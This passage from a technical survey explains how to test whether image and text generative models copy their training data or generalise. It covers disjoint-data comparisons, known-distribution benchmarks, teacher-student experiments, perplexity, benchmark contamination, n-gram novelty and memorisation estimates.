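In the table for the circle, two half-coverage samplers that miss the same half agree perfectly, as do two noise generators with the same output. This is the main weakness of the disjoint-data test, which detects errors that come from the particular training examples but not errors that come from the model's design. Agreement is therefore necessary for generalisation but not sufficient. Kadkhodaie and colleagues make this limitation explicit by defining generalisation as near-zero variance between models, whatever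 their shared bias.

Wang and colleagues split the face collection FFHQ into two sets of 30,000 images and fitted a simple linear model to each, using only the average image and the covariance between pixels. Given the same noise, the two linear models produced almost identical images. These matched more closely than the images from pairs of deep networks did, although the linear models captured far less about faces. The deep networks' images also resembled those of the linear models. Much of the agreement in such experiments may therefore come from simple statistics that any two large samples of faces share.

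They also found a flaw that separately trained networks share. With 3,000 training images, the networks no longer copied those images, but the faces they generated were too smooth and too close to the average face. The flaw disappeared at about 30,000 images. Testing whether the networks agree cannot detect it, because both err in the same direction.

The result also depends on how similarity is measured. Adding training data mostly reduced differences in coarse features, such as overall brightness and head shape, while differences in finer detail stayed the same or grew. Coarse features dominate pixel distance and cosine similarity, so two images can score as nearly identical even though their details still depend on the training set. Comparing fine detail separately, or in a feature space sensitive to it, would be a stricter test.

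The result can also depend on how much noise the models start from. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) trained pairs of models on separate sets of CelebA images. Once each model had 10,000 to 100,000 training images, the pair's outputs converged when starting from heavy noise, but still diverged when starting from real images with only a little noise added. An evaluator should therefore compare the models at several noise levels as well as on finished samples.

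### What the tests cost

Cross-validated leave-one-out scores take around 100 training runs, each on 90% of the data, which is feasible only for small models. The disjoint-data test takes two runs, but for the largest models even one extra run may require too much compute.

Each run also uses only half the data, so both models may copy even when a model trained on the full set would generalise. Disagreement between them is therefore ambiguous when data are scarce. Agreement is more reassuring, because doubling the data usually makes copying less likely. Copying also begins sooner with a smaller training set, so half-size models trained for the full number of steps will copy more than the model the developer plans to release. Training for the same number of passes through the data is a fairer comparison.

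Both tests measure a training method rather than one finished model. If the developer then trains a final model on all the data, the scores only predict how it will behave, so the developer still needs to run the tests for copies on that model's samples.

The two tests can use the same training runs. With two folds, each example is in one model's training set but not the other's, so the two models provide both paired samples and a rough leave-one-out score for every example. For diffusion models, the denoising loss can stand in for the likelihood. Two runs are too few to give a reliable score for any single image, but enough to compare thousands of images as a group.

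## Testing against a known distribution

Two models that agree can share the same mistake, and comparing them with each other will not reveal it. Finding it requires a comparison with the true distribution, which is unknown for data such as photographs or patient records. Evaluators can avoid this problem by choosing the distribution themselves. They either write a rule that defines the data or treat a trained model's outputs as the real data, then train other generators on samples from that source and measure how closely the generators match its distribution.

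### Which unseen combinations appear

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, trained GANs and VAEs on artificial images with features that a person or a simple program could measure, such as the number of objects or their colour. When every training image contained six dots, the generated images contained between four and nine. When every training image showed a disc that was either 30% or 40% red, the most common output was 35% red, which never occurred in training. The training sets held 100,000 to a million images, so a shortage of data does not explain these errors.

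The main experiments tested combinations of features. The discs could have five sizes, five proportions of red and 81 positions, which makes 2,025 combinations. The training images used only 10 to 400 of them. A second dataset showed three handwritten digits side by side. Of the 1,000 possible numbers, 10 to 160 appeared in training, each in many handwriting styles.

With 10 or 20 combinations in the training set, the models produced almost exactly those combinations. With about 100 or more, they produced nearly all the training combinations and many new ones. Networks with 3 million and 24 million parameters gave almost identical results, and halving or doubling the number of training images made no difference. A nearest-neighbour test would miss the memorisation at 10 or 20 combinations, because a model that generates only ten numbers can still generate them in new handwriting.

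The counting rule may account for part of this pattern. A combination counts as produced only if the model generates it at least a tenth as often as a training combination should appear. With ten training numbers, the cut-off is 1% of outputs. A model could spread half its output evenly over the other 990 numbers, about 0.05% on each, and still appear to have memorised perfectly. But an experiment that reported frequencies directly gave a similar result. Zhao and colleagues let one shape appear in only a quarter of the possible colours. With 16 possible pairings of shape and colour, the models rarely gave that shape a new colour, but with 81 they gave it all the colours almost evenly.

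A new combination shows generalisation if the rule allows all 1,000 numbers, but it is an error if the rule allows only the ten in the training data. The training data fit both rules, so the evaluator has to choose the rule before looking at the outputs.

### Counting outputs that are new and valid

Gili, Mauri and Perdomo-Ortiz (2022), in *Generalization Metrics for Practical Quantum Advantage in Generative Models*, use data for which a program can check the rule exactly. Their example is choosing 10 stocks out of 20, written as a string of 20 bits with exactly ten 1s. Of the 1,048,576 possible strings, 184,756 are valid. The evaluator trains a model on some of the valid strings, draws $Q$ samples, and computes four numbers:

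- *Exploration* is the share of samples that are not in the training set.
- *Validity* is the share of those new samples that obey the rule. (Gili and colleagues call it fidelity.)
- *Rate* is the share of all samples that are both new and valid, which equals exploration times validity.
- *Unseen coverage* is the share of the valid strings missing from the training set that appear at least once among the samples.

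We can apply this to the circle by rounding every position to a whole number, which gives 100 valid positions, ten of them in the training set. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 samples.

| Generator | Exploration | Validity | Rate | Unseen coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair sampler | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Copier | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Near-copier | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
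| Half-coverage sampler | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Noise generator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The measures detect every fault and identify its type. The near-copier fails only because rounding turns its samples back into training points. If the positions were a tenth of a unit apart, 90% of its samples would count as new and valid, and only its low unseen coverage, about 10%, would reveal the fault.

Gili and colleagues trained models on 1% of the valid stock selections and drew 100,000 samples from each model. The models included a *tensor network*, which computes a string's probability from a chain of small matrices, and two GANs, one of which had collapsed and produced a single string. The last two rows of the table follow from the definitions.

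| Model | Exploration | Validity | Rate | Unseen coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor network | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.409 |
| GAN | 0.995 | 0.263 | 0.261 | 0.006 |
| Collapsed GAN | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.000005 |
| Random bits | 0.998 | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.091 |
| Perfect generator | 0.990 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.418 |

The GAN's samples were valid somewhat more often than random bits, but they covered only about a fifteenth as much of the unseen set. The collapsed GAN had a perfect rate, so it would have ranked first on rate alone. If it had collapsed onto a training string, its scores would have matched those of a model that copies its training data, so evaluators should also count distinct outputs.

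Even a perfect generator covers only 42% of the unseen strings here, because 100,000 draws cannot reach them all. Each valid string has a chance of $1/|S|$ per draw, where $|S|$ is the number of valid strings, so the expected coverage is

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{|S|}\Big)^{Q}$$

Gili and colleagues divide by a slightly different figure, using the number of unseen valid strings in place of $|S|$. The difference is small when the model was trained on 1% of the valid strings, but it matters when the model was trained on half. Their formula then gives an ideal of 66%, although a perfect generator would reach only 42%. The tensor network reached 41.6% in that case, so the formula would make a nearly perfect model look poor.

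Too many draws cause the opposite problem, because even random guessing then finds most of the valid strings. Gili, Hibat-Allah and colleagues (2022), in *Do Quantum Circuit Born Machines Generalize?*, tested a quantum circuit on 12-bit strings, where a valid string has six 1s. With 10,000 draws from only 4,096 possible strings, the circuit scored 0.92 for coverage relative to the ideal and random bits scored 0.91. Their validity scores still differed clearly, at 0.65 for the circuit and 0.17 for random bits.

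### When the statistics match but the samples do not

A known distribution can also be used to check other measures. Raj, Mathur and Perdomo-Ortiz (2026), in *"Train classical, deploy quantum" requires rethinking generalization*, trained thirteen models on strings with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. For 16-bit strings, they could compute each model's KL divergence from the true distribution exactly. Ranking the models by unseen coverage gave nearly the same order as ranking them by this divergence (rank correlation 0.93).

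Some of the models were trained on a loss that compares the correlations between bits in the samples with those in the data. This loss was a worse guide to coverage. Two models whose losses differed by a factor of only 1.6 covered 17% and 52% of the unseen strings, while a perfect generator would have covered 54%.

Raj and colleagues also constructed a distribution over only 66 of the 924 valid 12-bit strings that has the same averages and pairwise correlations as the full set. A Fréchet distance computed on the bits would therefore be 0, as it is for the copier on the circle, even though the distribution leaves out 93% of the valid strings.

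A ranking of models on one known distribution may not hold on another. One quantum circuit in the study can only output strings with a fixed number of 1s. It matched the best models on the balanced strings because its design already enforced the rule. On a set of human genetic variants, where the number of 1s varies, the circuit covered 2.9% of the unseen sequences, while the best model covered 14.1%.

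The genetic data also show that validity is hard to define outside artificial problems. A sequence counted as valid only if it was among the 3,980 distinct sequences observed, so a plausible but unrecorded sequence counted as an error. Raj and colleagues note that real applications need a reliable way to check validity.

### A trained model as the truth

Rules of this kind cannot produce anything as complex as a photograph, so an evaluator who wants a known distribution over images can instead use a trained generator as the source. In *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) drew 100,000 images from Image-GPT, an autoregressive model trained on ImageNet pictures at 32 by 32 pixels. Because Image-GPT gives the exact probability of each image, they could estimate how far other models trained on these samples were from the source.

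The KL divergence was compared with common scores on models at various stages of training. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.70 between FID and the KL divergence. Extrapolating FID to an unlimited number of samples, a correction proposed by Chong and Forsyth, raised it to 0.81. FID thus detected large differences in quality but often misordered models that were close together. This approach only works for models whose likelihood, or a good bound on it, can be computed.

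*Probability flow distance* instead uses a property of diffusion models already described in the section on retraining, that a model with a fixed sampling procedure turns each pattern of noise into one image. *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance* defines the distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ as

$$\mathrm{PFD}(p,q)=\Big(\mathbb E_{x_T}\big\lVert \Psi(\Phi_p(x_T))-\Psi(\Phi_q(x_T))\big\rVert^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

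Here $x_T$ is the starting noise, $\Phi_p$ and $\Phi_q$ turn it into images under the two distributions, and $\Psi$ turns an image into a feature vector. To compute the distance, we give both models the same noise, measure how far apart the two images' features are, and take the root mean square over many noise patterns. If $\Psi$ leaves the pixels unchanged, the distance is 0 only when the two distributions are identical. If $\Psi$ is a feature network, the distance can be 0 even when the distributions differ, because the network may give different images the same features.

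The distance needs relatively few samples because the shared noise already pairs the images. A Wasserstein distance must find the best pairing between two independent sets of samples, and even two sets from the same distribution will differ. With shared noise, two identical models differ by 0 on every pair. For different models, the estimate is based on an ordinary average, and the computation grows linearly with the number of pairs rather than quadratically. In a test on five-dimensional Gaussians with 4,096 samples, this distance's error was about a fifth of the Wasserstein distance's.

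### Teacher and students

The paper uses this distance in a *teacher-student* experiment. The teacher, a diffusion model with 55.7 million parameters, trains on CIFAR-10, and its output then serves as the true distribution. It generates between 64 and 65,536 images ($2^6$ to $2^{16}$), and a student model trains on these images alone. The evaluator then gives teacher and student the same 10,000 fresh noise patterns and measures two distances:

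- The *generalisation error* is the distance from the student to the teacher.
- The *memorisation error* is the distance from the student to an ideal copier of the student's training set, whose output for any noise pattern can be calculated from a formula.

Suppose the true generator on the circle maps a random number $u$ to the position $100u$, and the copier outputs the training point nearest to that position. The copier then has a memorisation error of 0 and a generalisation error of 2.9. These values are swapped for the fair sampler.

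As the number of training images grew, the memorisation error rose and the generalisation error fell steadily. FID did not track this shift from copying to generalising, because it worsened at around 4,096 images, where the student models produced poor-looking pictures. Neither the training loss nor the test loss fell consistently with more data.

The paper counts this against FID, but FID and the distance computed with SSCD, the copy-detection network, measure different things. At 4,096 images, the students' pictures had roughly the same colours and layout as the teacher's pictures from the same noise, which lowers the SSCD distance. They also looked worse, which was correctly reflected in their FID. The gap between test and training loss did shrink as the data grew, and the paper recommends it as a rough guide to memorisation, though an untrained model has a small gap too.

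Student size mattered in a regular way. The paper tested ten students with 0.9 to 55.7 million parameters, and their error curves nearly coincided when plotted against

$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{|\theta|}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training images and $|\theta|$ the number of parameters. A student with four times as many parameters therefore needs about twice as many images to reach the same point between copying and generalising. Two larger networks trained on ImageNet followed the same pattern. A transformer, a different type of network, did not match a U-Net of similar size as closely. It had a higher generalisation error with 2,048 to 32,768 images and a lower one with 65,536.

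The third finding is that longer training can increase the generalisation error. With 64 or 4,096 images, the error reached its minimum early, then rose as the student began to memorise. With 65,536 images, it fell, rose and fell again, while the training and test losses kept falling. A developer watching only the losses would not know that the student was temporarily moving away from the teacher. Marion and Wu saw a similar double descent in distances to real images.

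### Separating shared errors from errors due to the data

A known truth also reveals the shared errors that the disjoint-data test misses. The squared generalisation error, averaged over training sets, splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[\text{error}^2\big]=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

The variance measures how much students trained on different data differ from their average, and the bias measures how far that average is from the teacher. Two half-coverage samplers that miss the same half of the circle have no variance but a large bias.

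With 65,536 training images, larger students had lower bias and higher variance, so a medium-sized student had the lowest error. With 2,048 images or fewer, larger students also had higher bias, which is surprising because a larger network should be able to fit the teacher better. This may be due to the estimation method, which approximates the average student from only two training runs. The average of two runs differs from the true average, so half of the true variance is counted as bias, and students that memorise small training sets have high variance.

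### From a chosen truth to natural images

The teacher is a network, so its images contain only the structure that a network of its kind has learned. The largest student has the same architecture and could in principle match the teacher exactly, but there may be no network that can match the distribution of real photographs. Models trained on natural images therefore probably have a larger bias than these experiments suggest. The paper also tried three types of diffusion model as teacher and student. The generalisation error was about 0.8 when the teacher or student was a *rectified flow*, the type with the worst FID, and about 0.7 for the other pairs. But every teacher was trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, so the comparison cannot show how results would change with a more natural source.

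FID assumes that Inception features follow a Gaussian distribution. Betzalel and colleagues tested this assumption and found signs that the features of images generated by Image-GPT are much closer to Gaussian than those of real ImageNet images. The average p-value was 0.0049 for the generated images and about $10^{-58}$ for the real ones. They suggest that the generated images share some characteristics with Inception because a neural network made them. The evidence is rough, since p-values also depend on the number of images, and the two sets differed little when tested with CLIP features.

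The findings also depend on the choice of features. With DINOv2 features instead of SSCD, the error with 65,536 images still fell twice, but it stayed roughly flat between the two drops instead of rising. The advantage of medium-sized students disappeared, and scores varied more between students of different sizes. The shift from copying to generalising appeared in every feature space tested, so it is the safest finding to extend to other data.

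The paper offers two reasons to expect its results to hold outside the experiment. First, models trained on real images also pass from copying to generalising as their data grow, and generalise early, before they memorise. Second, large image collections increasingly contain pictures made by other models, so ordinary training is coming to resemble the teacher-student set-up. The paper gives the example of LAION-5B, a collection of web images published in 2022.

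The first reason supports the general pattern but not the exact scaling with model size. The second is weaker for LAION-5B, which dates from about the time image generators first became popular and probably contains few generated pictures. Newer collections contain more, but they mix the output of many models with real photographs. A developer who wants realistic photographs also needs to know how closely the model's output matches real ones, and a small distance to a teacher is not evidence of that if the teacher is wrong.

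## Testing text generators

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce text one *token* (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Unlike most image generators, they can therefore give the exact probability of any example. Copying is also easier to define for text, because a passage either occurs word for word in the training data or it doesn't. But text adds a difficulty, because a good model has to repeat some of its training data, such as names, idioms and simple facts. The evaluator therefore has to separate ordinary language from recitation.

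### Cross-entropy and perplexity

The standard score is the *cross-entropy* $L$ on held-out text, which is the negative log-likelihood averaged over the tokens. *Perplexity* is $e^L$, which equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) reports a held-out loss of 3.2588 nats per token at the end of a new training run of the smallest GPT-2 model. This is a perplexity of 26, the same as for a uniform choice among 26 tokens. A model that treated all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens as equally likely would have a loss of 10.8. Comparing models that divide text into tokens differently requires a common unit, such as bits per character.

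The score measures only how well a model predicts real text from earlier words that a person wrote, never from its own output. A model that recites memorised documents 99 times in 100 can lose as little as 4.61 nats per document, by the mixture argument in the section on likelihood. Over 1,000 tokens, that would raise perplexity from 26.0 to 26.1. The score doesn't measure truth either. If half the web pages on a subject repeat the same mistake, the model with the lowest loss gives that mistake about half the probability.

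### The loss on text the model has not trained on yet

Developers can often estimate a model's held-out loss without a held-out set. Each training step computes the model's loss on a new batch of text, then adjusts the model to reduce it. If the batches come in random order and no text repeats, the model has not yet trained on the new batch, so the loss on that batch is an unbiased estimate of the held-out loss at that step. A single pass over the training set is standard for recent language models, according to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), so every batch in such a run provides an estimate.

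In 2019, developers usually made tens or hundreds of passes over a training dataset. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) recommended a single pass over a larger one. With one pass, models did not overfit, and the usual methods for preventing overfitting only slowed training.

The estimate is noisy because a batch is small. Averaging over recent batches reduces the noise but includes losses from slightly older and worse versions of the model. The loss on each batch must also be measured before the model is updated on it. In experiments on image classifiers, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports that a training step lowered the loss on its own batch far more than the loss on the whole training set or the test set.

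The estimate fails on a second pass, because the model has already trained on every batch. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) compares models trained on different amounts of distinct text, repeated to make up the difference. Those with less distinct text had a lower training loss but a higher validation loss, so the study relies on held-out text. Some models are still trained with repeated passes. Comma, for example, trained on 2 trillion tokens drawn from a collection of 464 billion (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, 2026), or more than four passes on average.

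Duplicate documents cause the same problem within a single pass, because the model has already trained on the first copy when it reaches the second.

### Contaminated held-out text

Duplicates spoil held-out text too. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, took 500 documents from the validation set of the Pile, a widely used training collection of 334 billion tokens, and cut each to 1,000 tokens. The training set contained 2.4% of these shortened documents in full, and 25% shared a run of at least 50 tokens with it.

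Even a small share of copied training text in the held-out set improves the score. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.26 on new text and 0.1 on text it has memorised. If 2.4% of the held-out tokens are memorised, the measured loss is 3.18 and the perplexity falls from 26 to 24, although the model has not improved.

Benchmarks, the sets of questions that developers use to compare models, leak in the same way. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched 46 terabytes of web text for the contents of 24 benchmarks. They called an entry dirty if at least 80% of its 50-character substrings appeared in the text. Twelve benchmarks had a significant number of dirty entries, and SQuAD, a reading test, had the highest share, at 40%. For reading tests they searched for the passage rather than the question, so the SQuAD figure does not mean that 40% of the answers had leaked.

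Exact search misses lightly edited copies. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) searched 1.4 trillion tokens for passages that matched the query even if some words were missing, added or replaced by similar ones. Exact matching had flagged 338 of 2,564 benchmark questions, and the looser search flagged 36 more. They read these and confirmed 29 as contaminated. In 11 of those cases, the corpus held the same problem with different numbers. For example, it had a question about two numbers with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, where the benchmark used 25 and 11.

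The safest held-out text is text people wrote after the training data was collected. Merrill and colleagues used later Reddit posts and scientific papers, since the Pile contains both.

### How much of the text is new

The usual test of novelty computes the share of *n-grams* (runs of $n$ consecutive tokens) in the generated text that occur nowhere in the training data. Merrill and colleagues illustrate it with single letters as tokens. If the training data are "hello" and "world" and the model writes "lloyd", one of the five letters is new (y), as are two of the four pairs (oy and yd), two of the three triples, and both runs of four.

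The chance that a sequence is new rises with its length, from almost zero for very short sequences to almost one for very long ones. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, and a collection of hundreds of billions of tokens contains most of the pairs that make sense. But the number of plausible sequences grows exponentially with length. Merrill and colleagues assume that 90% of tokens have at least 1.8 bits of uncertainty given the text before them. Under that assumption, the number of likely sequences roughly triples with each added token and is comparable to the size of the Pile at around 23 tokens. Beyond that length, nearly every sequence in uncontaminated text should be new. A novelty rate therefore means little without the rate for fresh human text at the same length.

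McCoy and colleagues published the first well-known results in 2021, and Merrill and colleagues summarise them. The models were small and had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. Of the pairs they generated, 2–3% were new, compared with 6% in human validation text. For longer sequences, the models' text was more novel than the human text, though this could partly reflect duplicates in the validation set, which make human text look less novel than it is.

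Merrill and colleagues repeated the test with Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. They used it to generate 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each, without a prompt, and compared these with human text written after the Pile was collected.

| Share of sequences that are new | 2 tokens | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 8% | 93% | 99% |
| Later human text | 5% | 98% | 100% |

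The model produced more new token pairs than people did but fewer new sequences of more than four tokens. Many of its copied passages were software licences and standard code. One 64-token passage from a licence occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile.

Larger models copied more, and so did models with more restrictive sampling. One common sampling setting, the *temperature*, makes likely tokens even likelier when it is below 1. Lowering it to 0.5 reduced the share of new 10-token sequences from 93% to 71%. Held-out loss doesn't depend on the temperature used to generate text, so perplexity would not have shown the difference. Evaluators should run novelty tests with the settings that users will have.

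High novelty is not a sign of good writing, since random words are also novel. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to rate expressions in short fiction by people and by models. An expression counted as creative only if it was original and made sense in context. About 91% of the ratings for the most novel quarter of expressions did not judge them creative. In text from two open models, more novel expressions were less likely to fit their context, a pattern that did not appear in human text.

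### Searching whole training sets

A search through trillions of tokens is fast if the data are sorted in advance. A *suffix array* lists every position in the collection in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so a program can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) use this method in *OLMoTrace* to match a model's answers against its entire training data of 4.6 trillion tokens, which takes 4.5 seconds for an answer of about 450 tokens. They warn that a match does not show that the matching document caused the model to write the passage.

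Counting exact matches gives only a minimum number of copies. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that a curly quotation mark or a moved line break is enough to hide a copy, and that a count of zero needs checking because a broken index also returns no matches.

Barmina and colleagues used the same kind of search on three open models and found that the amount of copying depends heavily on the prompt. They generated 10,000 texts of up to 256 tokens for each type of prompt and counted those that shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training data, since shorter matches can arise by chance. Their everyday sentences, which do not occur in full in the training data, still contained matches of up to 49 tokens. The ranges below cover four combinations of model and training collection.

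| Prompt | Texts with a match of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A new sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| None | 1.9–41.4% |

The third row is the standard method for extracting memorised text. It does not give an upper limit, because OLMo 3, a model with 32 billion parameters, copied most when it had no prompt. Of 100 matches inspected in that setting, 72 were coding exercises and other code. Duplicated boilerplate does not explain all the copying, because 6.6% of Comma's unprompted texts reproduced passages that occur only once in its training data. All three were base models, and the further training that turns a model into a chatbot could raise or lower the rates.

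### Copies in other words

Exact search misses paraphrased text and can also miss text with only small edits. When a programmer renames the variables in a piece of code, each new name breaks the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that exact tracing worked poorly on renamed code when passages were longer than about 15 tokens. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that one passage from *The Great Gatsby* had no measurable chance of appearing word for word, but an 86% chance of appearing with at most five edits.

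Looser matching can also change how models compare with people. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) measured the share of words in a text that belong to no matching sequence of 11 words or more. For novels, human authors scored 3.7% higher than the model OLMo Instruct when only exact matches counted. The gap was 16.3% when close paraphrases also counted, so much of the model's apparent novelty at that length came from rewording. Their method and that of Yoneda and colleagues both compare the meanings of individual words, and Yoneda and colleagues note that theirs cannot match "U.S." with "United States". Both methods would probably miss a passage rewritten sentence by sentence.

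### Memorisation of a single document

Finding a licence in a model's output says little about any one training document, because thousands of documents contain it. *Counterfactual memorisation* measures dependence on a single document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a document $x$ as

$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb E\big[M(x)\mid x\text{ in training}\big]-\mathbb E\big[M(x)\mid x\text{ not in training}\big]$$

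Here $M(x)$ is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the preceding text. The definition resembles the leave-one-out score, with accuracy in place of log-likelihood. The estimate used 400 models, each trained on a random quarter of about 2 million documents. About 100 models trained on any given document and the other 300 did not, so the same 400 models were enough to score every document.

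A news item in capital letters scored 0.65, so models that had trained on it predicted its tokens correctly 65 percentage points more often than models that had not. The hardest documents had low scores because even the models that trained on them could not learn them. Formulaic articles about share options also scored low, around 0.04, because models could learn the template from other copies. A low score therefore doesn't rule out recitation, and an evaluator also needs to search the training data. The scores probably overstate memorisation in ordinary practice, since each model made 60 passes over its data and began to overfit after about five.

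Training 400 models is impossible at commercial scale. *TRAP* (2026) explains that two models can be enough for an unbiased estimate if each document has an even chance of being in the training data, though the estimate for any one document will be noisy. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes avoiding retraining by comparing a document's loss with the loss on unseen strings of similar frequency.

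### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, count memorisation in bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language. For a text $x$, their measure comes to

$$\max\left(0,\ \log_2\frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

The score is how many fewer bits the trained model needs than the reference to compress the text. A sum that any competent model can work out scores about zero, even if it was in the training data.

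One study measured how much a model can memorise by training models on random tokens, which have no patterns to learn. The number of memorised bits rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of the 7 terabytes that one such model was trained on. This is a large extrapolation, because the models listed in the study had at most 7 million parameters.

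Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites about 2 bits per parameter from experiments with made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the random-data procedure to different models and found only 0.8. Capacity evidently depends on a model's design and training, so 3.6 is not a reliable constant.

Morris and colleagues conclude that most modern models have trained on too much text for anyone to tell reliably whether an average document was in the training data. But models memorise some documents far more than others, so an average over the training set doesn't show how much of a particular book a model has memorised. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B appears to have memorised some books in their entirety and little of others.

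### When the training data are secret

Most commercial developers do not publish their training data. Outsiders can still compute a model's loss on text written after its cut-off date, if the service returns probabilities, and can search a public collection of text in place of the training data. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) searched 10 terabytes of web text from before March 2022. They gave commercial and open models ordinary writing tasks and found that 7% to 15% of the output, depending on the model, consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appear online. These rates are lower bounds on copying from the real training data, which may include newer or private text.

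Some overlap is just common phrasing, so two comparisons tested for memorisation. Human answers to the same kinds of task overlapped less, with a median of zero, apart from some plagiarised film reviews. The models' news articles also overlapped almost twice as much for events before the cut-off date as for events after it. That suggests memorisation as well as common phrasing.

The approach of Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, tests individual passages and doesn't require a copy of the training data:

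1. Choose a passage that the model may have trained on, and collect $N$ similar passages that it cannot have trained on, such as encyclopedia entries written after the cut-off date.
2. Give the model the beginning of each passage and compute the probability that it continues with the exact original words.
3. Count the new passages whose probability is at least as high as that of the suspect passage, add 1, and divide by $N+1$.

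If the result is at most 0.01, the evaluator concludes that the model has memorised the passage. As long as the new passages are a fair match, this rule wrongly flags a passage the model never trained on at most 1% of the time. A result as low as 0.01 requires at least 99 new passages.

The comparison matters most for short passages. On Wikipedia entries, the model OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.5% of 10-token continuations from its training data and 1.8% of those from later entries, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was predictable text. Barmina and colleagues note that with 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.02%. Cooper and colleagues also tried an older method, which searches for a short prompt that makes the model produce a given sentence. It worked on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after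 the model's training ended.

For Llama 3.1 70B and books, the threshold for 50-token passages was between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. A passage can therefore be evidence of memorisation even if no user would ever see the model write it, so finding this evidence takes access to the model's probabilities. A passage below the threshold may still be memorised, since a different prompt might make the model generate it.

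## Checking whether a test works

Cooper and colleagues tested the older prompt-search method on text that the model could not have trained on, so any alarm was false. The difficulty of these cases matters a lot, because the method had passed its inventors' checks on random strings of tokens and on news sentences from after the model's training, but it flagged the basketball player's remark.

The same approach works for any score of fidelity, coverage or copying, and it needs no new model:

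1. Put held-out real data in the place of the generated samples, several times with different random draws. The average is the best score a generator can expect, and the spread shows how much of any difference is chance.
2. Replace 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and more of these real examples with exact copies of training examples. Note the smallest share that moves the score outside the spread from step 1.
3. Repeat step 2 with cropped, blurred and mirrored copies.
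4. Replace some of the real examples with noise, then start again and remove whole classes. A fidelity score should react to the noise, a coverage score to the missing classes, and a copying score to neither.
5. Score the actual generator twice, once against its training set and once against an equally large set of real data it never saw. If the generator copies, a copying score should change.

### Real data in place of samples

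*Precision* and *recall* are common measures of fidelity and coverage. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball centred on a real image, where each ball reaches to that image's nearest (or $k$-th nearest) real neighbour. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images. Both run from 0 to 1, so a reader would expect a perfect generator to score 1.

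When Vashist and colleagues scored random ImageNet training images against 10,000 other real images, precision was 0.51 and recall about 0.5. A generator with a precision of 0.5 in this set-up therefore scores about as well as real data. A variant called symmetric precision fell from 0.50 to 0.17 as the number of real images standing in for generated samples rose from 10,000 to 50,000. It fell because symmetric precision also checks whether the ball around each sample contains a reference image, and those balls shrink as samples are added. Symmetric precision therefore cannot be compared between papers that used different sample counts.

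*A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (Deo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proposed a score for MRI scans that runs from −1 for a copy to +1 for a novel image, with 0 for ordinary similarity between unrelated scans. Unseen real scans should score about 0, but they averaged between 0.70 and 0.74 on the three datasets. This may be because the random halves of the training set that define the zero point can share scans. The score is still usable because it barely varies for real data, but a user who treated 0 as normal would miss many copies.

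### Planting copies

Deo and colleagues planted copies in sets of unseen brain, knee and spine scans by replacing 5%, 15%, 30% and 45% of the scans with training scans. They altered some of the copies with added noise, changed brightness, small rotations or mirroring. FID improved as the share of copies grew, because it was measured against the training data, which the sets increasingly resembled. Authenticity detected the copies, but its value depended heavily on the type of alteration. The three-sample score $C_T$ also changed, and varied more between alterations.

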